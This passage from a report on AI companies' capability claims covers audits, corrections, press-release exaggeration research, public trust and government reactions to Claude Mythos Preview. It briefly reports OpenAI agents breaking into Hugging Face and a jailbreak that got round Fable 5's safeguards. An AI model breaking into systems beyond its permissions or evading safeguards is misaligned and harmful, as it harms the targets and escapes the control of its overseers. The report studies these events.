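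The researchers dispute this. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The three also feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

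Korbak said he was told he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further explanation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) described the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators.

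Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share forbidden information, and OpenAI has good reasons to protect details that would help rivals or attackers. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policy to judge. The dispute doesn't show that OpenAI misstated what any model could do. But evaluators rely on staff to answer their questions, and employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less. An access agreement could reduce that uncertainty by naming the subjects staff may discuss and the person who decides unclear cases.

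### What an audit would add

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want regular audits to replace these improvised arrangements. Auditors would check a developer's claims about safety and security against confidential records, interviews with staff and the model's internal workings. The proposal has four levels of assurance:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly speak only about a particular system.
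- **Level 2** gives auditors more confidential information and covers risks across the whole company. The proposal makes this the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **Level 3** requires auditors to take still less on trust. It is not yet feasible.
- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not feasible yet either.

In the invented example, a level 1 auditor could repeat the single-attempt test, get 62% and confirm the report to the regulator without learning about the 80%. An auditor with the records of every test run would probably find both figures, unless the company had hidden some of the records. A favourable audit at a low level therefore confirms only that the evidence the company supplied was sound, and that evidence may be incomplete.

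Audits also go out of date. OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 in the last days before launch, so an audit finished a week earlier would have covered a different version. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each conclusion holds and withdraw that conclusion if those conditions change.

Auditors who depend on fees from the company also have a reason to please it. The proposal would make auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It would also stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and create a body to oversee auditors, like the one for auditors of US listed companies. Some of the paper's authors work for groups that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the idea. They do warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Even a good system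 would leave out much ordinary advertising, such as claims that a model codes as well as an engineer, because the audits would cover only safety and security.

### Corrections

When a check shows that a statement was wrong, the company should tell the people who relied on it. A good correction repeats the original claim, explains what was wrong with it, gives the right figure and appears in the same channel as the claim. The invented company could write this on the page that carried its advertisement:

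> We said our model resolves 80% of real software issues, matching expert engineers. That figure came from a benchmark on which the model had eight attempts at each task. With one attempt, it solves 62%. We have not tested engineers on these tasks, so we withdraw the comparison.

It should send the same notice to existing customers and to its regulator.

Two OpenAI cases show the difference between a prompt correction and a quiet edit. Weil deleted his false post about the Erdős problems within days and said publicly that he had misunderstood a colleague, so anyone following the story could learn that the claim was wrong and why. He would have done better to leave the post up with a correction stating that GPT-5 had found existing solutions and no new ones. Only archived copies revealed the changes to the GPT-6 Astra launch post. Someone who read the lower hallucination rate on launch day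 and never returned would not know that OpenAI had gone back to the higher one. The changed figures may have been right, but readers couldn't tell why OpenAI had made each change.

Statements that have merely gone out of date deserve a note too. METR once listed finding new cybersecurity exploits among the things that AI might do in future. When it removed the item, it noted in a footnote that the list used to include it and that AI systems can now do it.

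*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured quiet edits to companies' safety frameworks, though nobody seems to have counted such edits to benchmark scores. It traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions and checked whether each company's own account of the revision identified the important changes. The accounts missed 64% of those changes, or 30% if naming the general subject of a change is enough. Companies also replaced nine files with altered text under the same web address or version label, so two readers could have different documents with the same name.

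Some of these omissions are probably accidental, because the people who write a list of changes may record only the ones they had in mind. Accidental omissions would not explain why companies failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment but only 52% of those that strengthened one. Zhu used a Claude model for the first round of classification and personally settled the doubtful cases. No second person classified the changes independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern. The nonprofit Midas Project also tracks edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones.

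Anthropic avoids most of the problem by publishing a redline, a copy of the document with every change marked. Zhu checked one in full and found that it showed all five important changes, including two that the company's written summaries had not properly identified. Readers still have to work out which changes matter. Developers could do the same for a launch post by listing each altered figure with its old and new values, the date and the reason.

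## How press releases become exaggerated news

Many people who hear about a new AI model never see the company's launch post or any correction to it. They read a news story by a reporter who may have relied on the company's announcement. The best evidence on how claims change as they become news comes from health research, where a news story can be compared with the press release and the scientific paper behind it.

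### Comparing the paper, the press release and the news

Researchers measure exaggeration by rating the strength of a claim on a fixed scale in the paper, the press release and the news story, then comparing the three ratings. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) used a seven-level scale for claims about cause. On that scale, "wine is linked to cancer" is weaker than "wine might increase cancer risk", which is weaker than "wine increases cancer risk". If the paper found only an association but the press release states that wine increases the risk, the release exaggerates. If the news story then repeats the release's claim, the exaggeration began in the release.

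The researchers also looked for advice that was more direct than any in the paper, and for claims about people based on studies of animals, cells or simulations. For claims about cause, they coded the title and first two sentences of each release and story, because press officers and reporters nearly always put the main claim there. They studied 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued on health research in 2011, along with the matching papers and 668 news stories. A second person coded about a quarter of the material, and the two coders agreed 91% of the time.

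| Kind of exaggeration | Releases containing it | News stories containing it when the release did | News stories containing it when the release did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Stronger claim about cause | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Leap from animals or cells to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The shares in the second column are based only on the releases to which each test applied. For claims about cause, those were the 182 releases about correlational studies.

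The odds ratios look more dramatic than the percentages. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For claims about cause, the odds of an exaggerated story were about 4.3 (0.81/0.19) after an exaggerated release and about 0.2 (0.18/0.82) after any other release. The odds ratio is therefore about 20, but an exaggerated story was only 4.5 times as likely after an exaggerated release as after any other (81% versus 18%).

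By the same percentages, roughly 75 of the 105 stories that exaggerated a claim about cause followed a press release that had already exaggerated it. Reporters and editors probably introduced the exaggeration in most of the others. Sumner and colleagues hold the scientists mostly responsible, who normally help draft a university's press release and approve it before it goes out.

Exaggeration can start before the press release, in the paper's own summary. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (2012) examined 41 medical trials and found "spin", or misleadingly favourable presentation, in the summaries of 17 papers. For 16 of those 17, the press release and the news had the same spin. Of the 24 papers with no spin in their summaries, only three had a press release with spin.

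### Other explanations and replications

The 2014 study can't show that exaggerated releases cause exaggerated news, because the researchers only observed what press officers and reporters wrote. A press officer and a reporter might independently overstate a striking result, or a scientist might make the same exaggerated claim to both. Either would produce a correlation even if the reporter never read the release. Direct influence is still likely, since reporters often take quotes and facts from press releases.

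Sumner and colleagues measured exaggeration against the original paper but did not judge whether the paper's own conclusions were justified, so they missed any exaggeration already in it. They may also have counted fair statements as exaggerated when the paper was unusually cautious.

Later studies mostly found the same link for claims about cause. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) covered 534 releases from leading journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. News stories exaggerated causal claims 80% of the time when the release did and 26% of the time when it did not. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the original study with 348 university releases from 2014 and 2015, and the corresponding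 rates were 82% and 16%.

The repeat study did not reproduce the result for advice. In it, 49% of stories contained exaggerated advice when the press release did, compared with 60% when it did not, and the difference could easily be chance. Bratton and colleagues think the definition of exaggerated advice explains this. If a paper links chocolate to better health and a reporter adds a warning not to eat too much of it, the coding rules count that warning as exaggerated advice. Anyone who codes AI news will need to separate misleading additions from helpful ones.

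The share of relevant releases that applied findings from animals to humans fell from 36% in 2011 to 21% in the repeat study. By then, many UK universities had promised to mention animal research openly in their press releases. Bratton and colleagues think this promise probably explains the fall, which suggests that institutions can change their wording when they agree on a specific rule.

### A trial of reworded press releases

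To test whether the wording of a release changes the news, researchers have to alter it. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, did this with nine UK press offices, which sent them 312 health releases just before issue. The researchers assigned each release at random to one of four groups:

- **New wording:** they suggested a headline and main claim that matched the evidence, with words such as "may" or "linked" for observational studies and direct statements for experiments.
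- **Explanation:** they suggested a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect.
- **Both:** they made both kinds of suggestion.
- **Control:** they suggested only an irrelevant change, such as "drink" for "beverage".

Press offices could reject any suggestion. Two researchers then coded the 2,257 news stories that followed, without knowing which group each release belonged to.

The fairest comparison is between the groups as randomly assigned. Where the researchers had tried to improve the wording, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% elsewhere. This small gain came only from the group that received both suggestions, where 62% of headlines matched. In the group that received new wording alone, 49% did, slightly below the control group's 52%. The stories' main claims matched the evidence at similar rates, 62% where the researchers had tried to improve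 the wording and 60% elsewhere.

The groups differed so little partly because the press offices had already become more careful. Among releases about observational studies, 82% had a suitably cautious main claim when the researchers made no suggestion, compared with 91% when they did. Reporters therefore saw similar wording in every group.

Adams and colleagues also compared releases by their final wording, regardless of group. The main claim in the news matched the evidence 67% of the time when the release's main claim did, and 39% of the time when the release's did not. For headlines, the figures were 60% and 32%. These differences are large but, again, correlational. Careful press offices may deal with different studies or reporters from careless ones.

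When the press release didn't mention whether the study could show cause, fewer than 1% of news stories did. Including such a caveat in the release raised that to only 20%, so a caveat is a poor remedy for an exaggerated main claim.

### How spin changes readers' beliefs

Exaggerated news matters more if readers believe it. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) took 30 real news stories about drugs and rewrote each one without spin. They gave 900 members of a US online community for patients and carers one story each, either original or rewritten. The readers rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

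| Study described in the story | Average rating with spin | Average rating without spin |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or animal study | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Early human trial without randomisation | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Later randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 |

Because readers were randomly assigned to a version, the different wording almost certainly caused the different ratings. But the researchers also added warnings when they removed the spin, for example that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells are approved for patients. These warnings may account for much of the effect.

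The effect of ordinary news may also be smaller than the trials found, because the researchers picked stories with a lot of spin. Only about one in 90 invited people took part, and most of those were women over 50. The trials measured beliefs about a treatment, not whether anyone took it.

Spin can also influence experts. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* describes an earlier trial in which cancer researchers read summaries of medical studies. They rated the treatment 0.71 points higher when the summary contained spin. They also thought those studies were less rigorous, but were more interested in reading the full paper. Technical knowledge may therefore give investors and officials only partial protection from a flattering launch post, although neither trial tested claims about AI.

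### Whether caveats cost coverage

The studies found little evidence that reporters ignore cautious press releases, though press officers may leave out caveats for fear that they will. In the 2014 study, 57% of releases with an exaggerated claim about cause received coverage, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the 2016 study of journals, 34% of releases with exaggerated advice received coverage, compared with 53% of the rest.

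The 2016 study combined its data with the original study's university press releases from 2011 to examine the effect of caveats. Of the releases with a caveat about cause, 63% received news coverage, compared with 47% of those without one. Caveats probably don't attract reporters, but press officers may add them more often when they are already confident of coverage.

The randomised trial avoids that problem. Releases received coverage 55% of the time whether or not the researchers had suggested more accurate wording. Releases with suggested explanations received coverage 53% of the time, compared with 56% for those without, a difference that could be chance. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss of coverage, since the margin of error for more accurate wording allows a fall from 55% to about 46%. It was also a weak test of whether cautious wording reduces coverage, because the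 groups' final wording was so similar.

Bratton and colleagues mention two further results. In an experiment with trainee journalists, neither a caveat nor a weaker claim changed which releases they judged newsworthy. They chose mainly by the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience. But a Dutch study of 129 university releases found that exaggerated ones were about 1.5 times as likely to receive coverage. Overall, the evidence suggests that health press offices lose little or no coverage by being accurate, though exaggeration may increase coverage in some places.

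Careful wording should be even less likely to lose large AI developers news coverage, since reporters will cover a major new model anyway. An unknown startup may face a harder choice between careful wording and coverage.

### Wording rules for AI companies

In the trial, most of the stories repeated a well-worded main claim, while few repeated a separate caveat. An AI company should therefore make the main claim itself accurate, instead of correcting it further down the page. Four rules follow for capability statements:

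1. Match the verb to the evidence.
2. Name the test and the number of attempts.
3. Put the main limit beside the main number.
4. Say which people took part in any comparison, and under what conditions.

The first rule works differently for AI than for health. A health reporter can often repair a claim by changing "increases" to "may increase". "Our model may resolve 80% of software issues" is no improvement, because readers can't tell what is uncertain. AI companies more often go wrong by treating a result on a test as a result in everyday work. The past tense and a named test prevent this, as in these examples with invented figures:

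| Evidence | Wording that fits | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| One success | "has solved one problem of this kind" | "solves problems of this kind" |
| A benchmark score | "solved 62% of the tasks in the benchmark" | "resolves 62% of real software issues" |
| A trial with customers | "solved 45% of the issues in a trial at 12 companies" | "will solve 45% of your issues" |
| People and model given the same tasks | "solved as many tasks as 20 engineers did on average, with two hours for each task" | "matches expert engineers" |

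The third rule matters because, as journalists have repeatedly pointed out, few people read a whole article. *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations* reports that the press officers interviewed cared whether a release contained a caveat, but not necessarily where. OpenAI could have followed the rule by printing GPT-6 Astra's standard-harness score on ARC-AGI-3 next to the 99.9% in its launch table.

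Suppose the benchmark behind the invented company's "resolves 80% of real software issues, matching expert engineers" is called FixTest. By these rules, the company would write:

> Our model solved 62% of the issues in FixTest on its first attempt. FixTest has 500 issues from public Python projects. When we allowed eight attempts at each issue, at least one attempt succeeded on 80% of the issues, but we needed the benchmark's hidden tests to tell which attempts had succeeded.

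The new version leads with the single-attempt figure and drops the untested comparison with engineers. If there is room for only one line, "Solved 62% of FixTest issues on the first attempt" is still accurate. A reporter who copies the new version or the single line will not mislead readers about the number of attempts.

The company may still object that a rival will go on advertising 80%, and that a customer who compares this with the company's 62% may choose the worse product. The worry is fair, because the health studies measured news coverage, not sales. The company can reduce this risk by keeping its own 80% in the text and stating the conditions behind it, so that customers know which conditions to ask the rival about.

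### When the company is the only source

The health findings may not fully apply to AI companies. A university press release usually describes a peer-reviewed paper that anyone can compare with the release. But an AI company may publish a number with no paper, or with only a system card that it wrote itself.

Without an independent baseline, the coding method can miss exaggeration. If a story about the invented company ran under the headline "AI now fixes four in five software bugs", a researcher who compared it with the advertisement would conclude that the reporter had repeated the claim faithfully. Only a comparison with the company's test records would reveal the exaggeration. A study of AI news that used launch posts as its baseline would therefore underestimate the exaggeration.

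Companies also gain more directly from exaggeration than universities do, since it can bring in customers and investment. The health studies provide slight evidence that such incentives matter. Journals exaggerated claims about cause in 21% of their press releases, compared with 33% for universities, and Sumner and colleagues suggest that journals feel less pressure to compete for attention. If they are right, we would expect AI companies in a close race to exaggerate more than journals or universities. But reporters may trust a company less than a university, and a company's rivals have good reason to point out its mistakes.

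A company can also reach the public directly through its own posts, which better journalism would not change. If the company worded those posts better, the news stories based on them would improve too.

### How closely AI news follows company announcements

Early research found that companies largely set the agenda for AI news. In 2018, the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* analysed eight months of coverage in six UK outlets. Nielsen recounts in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen, then the institute's director, concluded from this and later research that reporters often took claims about AI at face value.

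Newer studies give a more mixed picture. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) examined newspapers in Switzerland, Germany, the UK and the US from November 2020 to November 2022. Business people and scientists were prominent voices, and most positions in the coverage were favourable to AI, but journalists supplied much of the context themselves.

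*Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found a generally cautious tone in 208 articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers. Outside voices may make a story more critical, or reporters may look for them mainly when a product is already controversial. The study can't separate these two explanations.

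Corvinus University of Budapest's press release *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI's future as much as the technology itself* (2026) exaggerates the university's own study. Vicsek and colleagues analysed newspaper articles, which can't show how much the media affects the technology. Their paper does discuss earlier theories that expectations influence investment, but the headline presents this idea as a finding and adds that the media's influence on AI's future is as large as the technology's.

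Those two studies cover the period before ChatGPT, so they are a weak guide to AI news in late 2026. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research on newspapers in the US, the Netherlands and Brazil up to September 2023, which found more critical reporting than earlier researchers had assumed. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, an analysis of US coverage, found that established news organisations had moved beyond their early optimism and often wrote about disinformation, job losses and other dangers. In October 2026, *The Many Morals of AI* reported that North American news about AI leaned more towards caution than news elsewhere, partly because the region's journalism is generally more negative.

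However, a story can be negative without being sceptical. The headline "AI that matches expert engineers threatens thousands of jobs" is gloomy, but it accepts the invented company's claim in full. Studies that measure only tone would count it as critical coverage. To find out whether reporters check what companies tell them, researchers would need to record whether each story names the test, gives its conditions and quotes someone who has tried the model independently.

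People who study and report on AI still see too little checking of companies' claims. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, Felix Simon of the Oxford Internet Institute said that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Marisa Porto of the University of North Carolina blamed the speed of releases and the economics of news, which reward whatever is newest. She thought the biggest gap was in follow-up reporting on whether products actually worked. These are expert impressions rather than counts, and there are clear exceptions, such as Fortune's comparison of archived copies of the Astra launch post.

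Even a reporter on a tight deadline can ask the invented company which benchmark it used, how many attempts the model had and which engineers it tested. If the company answers, the story can lead with the 62%. If it refuses, the reporter can attribute the 80% to the company and add in the same sentence that the company would not explain how it got the figure. Six months later, the reporter can ask customers how many of their own issues the model has fixed.

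## What statements do to public opinion and policy

People rely more on a model when someone tells them it is accurate. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested this on 1,994 online workers in the US, who predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Each worker made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then switch to it. The researchers told some workers that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and gave the rest no figure. Everyone saw the same 40 predictions from the model, so only the stated accuracy differed.

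Workers who were told the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than those who were told 60% or 70%, or were given no figure. The effect was modest, and stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched. Halfway through, the workers learned that the model had been right on 80% of the cases so far. After that, stated accuracy explained only about 1.4% of the variation.

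However, a claim about a model's accuracy can still affect people's trust after they see the model perform. In a follow-up with 757 people, some saw the model get only 55% of its first cases right. After that, it made no clear difference whether they had been told it was 60% or 90% accurate. But in a third experiment, with 1,042 people, those who had been told 90% still trusted the model more than those who had been told 50%, even after seeing it do that badly. Nobody in these experiments was told 80%, so the results don't show how much more people would rely on the invented company's model if it advertised 80% instead of 62%.

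Those models gave one-word answers, while a chatbot can argue for its answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed hard reasoning questions with a chatbot that had been instructed to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went on to follow the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the always-right one 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%, which was not a reliable difference.

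The researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong, so the participants had little knowledge to check the advice against. The participants were also judging a chatbot's advice, not a company's advertisement. But the result suggests that people are more likely to recognize a false claim when they have some way to check it. A programmer who buys the invented company's model will soon notice when its code fails, while a legislator who reads that it "resolves 80% of real software issues" will probably never get that feedback.

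### Labels, warnings and wording

A company can raise expectations of a product just by saying it uses AI. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and falsely told them that AI was assisting it in two of three rounds. On a seven-point scale, the students rated their expected performance at 3.6 with the plain mouse and about 5.6 with each "AI" version. Their speed and accuracy stayed the same. The sample was small, and students rated the versions against one another, which probably encouraged them to expect a difference.

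Companies would have a reason to stop exaggerating if customers punished them for it. *AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) tested whether customers do, using 401 Americans who read about a fictional health insurer and then learned whether it had told the truth about using AI. People thought worse of the insurer when it had falsely denied using AI than when it had truthfully said it used none. Falsely claiming to use AI had no such effect. The experiment tested claims about whether a company used AI, not how well the AI worked. Customers who had paid for a coding model that failed might be much less forgiving.

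Warnings can lower people's trust in a chatbot without making most of them more confident about when to rely on it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard disclaimer with a set of cards explaining the risks of using chatbots for health information. Among 500 people, the cards reduced trust by a little under half a standard deviation, and cards written specifically about health reduced it further. Only participants who already understood AI fairly well became more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. The study measured confidence, so we don't know whether anyone's decisions improved.

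*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for behaviour. The researchers recruited 2,800 people to discuss a personal dispute with a chatbot that always took their side. Labels warning of the chatbot's flattery changed what people thought of it, but not how much it influenced their belief that they were right or their desire to make up with the other person.

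These results are discouraging for a proposal by Gaurav Laroia and Charlotte Slaiman, two former advisers at the US Federal Trade Commission. They want a large public campaign to correct people's ideas about AI, like the anti-smoking campaigns that tobacco companies' legal settlements paid for. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, they called the present situation "an asymmetric battle on messaging with the companies". A campaign might make people more wary of chatbots in general without making them better at judging a particular claim.

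Critics also blame human-like language, such as saying that a model "thinks". *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that such language helps produce the misperceptions on which hype depends. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 people articles about AI in either human-like or plainer wording. The wording made almost no difference to readers' views on safety, jobs or AI's effect on society. Years of such language could still have an effect that one sitting would not reveal. But in a single announcement, the company's claims probably matter more than whether it writes "thinks" or "computes".

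### Whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out other concerns

Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence on safety testing is weaker because the questions before and after were different and always came in the same order. The researchers also compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, so some of the change could have come from taking the survey twice.

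Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI's existential risks, present harms or benefits, except for a control group, which read none.

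Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests. The next, larger experiment found no such drop. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

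This is good evidence that individual readers aren't distracted, at least over a few minutes. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a parliament that spends a month on one bill has a month less for others, whereas survey respondents can rate every risk as serious. The experiments also took place in 2024, and participants read news headlines rather than warnings from the companies.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which liberal and conservative Americans gave running reactions to a script arguing for AI safety rules. In July 2026, the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. After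 hearing this story, which was new to most of them, participants became much more willing to take catastrophic risks seriously.

The comparison isn't a proper experiment, because Engagious used different groups in each round and changed other parts of the script. It was also looking for messages that would build support for regulation. Still, an event could plausibly persuade people who distrust the company. Participants in the first round also supported the six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the executives' warnings may not have been needed to win that support.

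Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about threats to jobs and children moved people most, and those about existential risk moved them least. Several of the researchers work for groups that campaign on AI or advise on policy, but their result fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about present harms than about existential risk.

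### What surveys can show

Many Americans were already worried about AI before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that 70% of 1,741 registered voters surveyed in February expected AI to change their lives within five years. Of those, 43% expected the change to be negative and 25% positive. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 people in February and March, and 41% of those with jobs were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

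Surveys after the announcement found strong support for regulation. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 65% of voters surveyed in June preferred required government review of the most capable models, while 22% preferred voluntary review. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), based on a survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89% wanted companies to publish their safety test results.

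None of this shows that companies' statements changed anyone's mind. The surveys asked different questions of different groups, so the February and June results can't be compared directly. Even if the surveys had matched, a change in opinion could have come from friends, employers, the news or people's own use of AI. Results also depend on how a question is asked. In AIPI's survey, support for banning local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when voters could choose standards instead.

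Surveys can also miss a real effect. Suppose an announcement reaches one adult in five and raises support for a new law by 10 percentage points among them. National support would rise by only 2 points. Verasight's margin of error is 2.8 points, and the margin for a change between two such surveys is about 4 (2.8 × √2), so the rise would be indistinguishable from sampling error.

Many people miss events that dominate AI news. In Verasight's survey, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to say whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety. To measure the effect of a company's claim, researchers would need to show it to a random half of a sample and compare that half's answers with the other half's.

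### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

Officials and security specialists pay closer attention to such announcements than the public does. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview "demonstrates a leap" in finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release, so it gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing, a program to secure important software, with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models.

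The restriction also kept most outsiders from checking the claim. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who thought it "smells overhyped" because Anthropic was praising a powerful model that others could not evaluate. The sceptic accepted some of the results but wanted to know the test conditions and how much people had helped the model.

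The UK's AI Security Institute did get access. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, calls the model a step up from earlier ones, with a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But the institute could not tell whether Mythos Preview could break into well-defended systems, Tom Quinn reported for the news site Digit.

In its June review, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was clearly better than GPT-5.5. Sceptics who had argued that the two models were equally good were relying on tests of an early internal version of Mythos Preview or on benchmarks where both models had scored close to the maximum.

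The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 large organizations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much money. Separating the two explanations would require giving an older model and Mythos Preview the same code and budget.

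Tests on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggest that older AI tools were already good. Its maintainers had scanned the code with several of them before Mythos Preview was used. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs, so there may have been little left to find. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model to be as good as elite human researchers.

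Commentators may have made stronger claims about Mythos than Anthropic did. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours answered critics of an explainer video that the organization had posted within days of the announcement. He put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at "50/50".

### What governments did, and why

Governments acted before Epoch AI published its review. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) summarizes the main steps in the US:

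- **May 21:** New York's financial regulator warned banks and other firms that AI models could now find and exploit flaws with unprecedented speed, and urged them to strengthen their defences before such models became widely available.
- **June 2:** President Trump signed an executive order creating a clearinghouse where officials and industry leaders would find and fix software flaws. It also set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", and a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to them.
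- **June 12:** Anthropic said the government had ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To comply, it switched both off for every customer.

The June 12 order did not cover Mythos Preview. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier, and it understood the government to be worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5, meaning a way around its safeguards. Anthropic objected that the technique had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It later released successors to both models.

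It is hard to tell whether officials were responding to Anthropic's statement or to what the model could do. If they were responding to the statement, they would have acted even if the model had been weaker than Anthropic said. If they were responding to the model's capabilities, they would have acted eventually even without a statement, once organizations noticed the new flaws and attacks.

The UK institute ran its test mainly in response to AI's hacking skills, which it has tracked since 2023, and drew its own conclusions. Companies' statements probably had more influence on New York's letter, since it warned about models that few of the firms receiving it could try. But by then the regulator could also have known about the UK test and the rise in recorded flaws.

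The executive order came eight weeks after the announcement, but its classified process could let officials decide for themselves which models are dangerous. If they test the models, an exaggerated launch post should have little effect on which ones the scheme covers. Officials also already had reasons to act because of other models. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the policy institute IAPS urged officials to treat Mythos as a national security risk but noted that models had shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025. It also described Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as a notable jump.

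The more specific trigger for the suspension was the reported jailbreak. But a jailbreak matters only if the model is dangerous without its safeguards, and Anthropic had said publicly that models of this kind were. Its April warning and its June objection can both be right, because a model may be able to do great damage without its safeguards even if a particular jailbreak gives access to very little of that ability. Officials who remembered the warning still had an understandable reason to be cautious.

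### How errors mislead policy

A statement does the most damage when it changes whether officials act. Suppose a safety rule would cost $50 million. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the rule will prevent $1 billion of damage; otherwise it will prevent nothing. The rule is worth its cost if there is more than a 5% chance that the model has the ability.

Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance, but a company's modest report persuades officials that it is 2%. They will reject a rule with an expected net benefit of $50 million (10% of $1 billion, minus the rule's $50 million cost). If the evidence supports 2% and an exaggerated warning persuades them that it is 10%, they will adopt the rule at an expected net loss of $30 million. A statement that moves their estimate from 60% to 40% causes a larger error but does not change their decision, because the rule is worthwhile at either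 figure.

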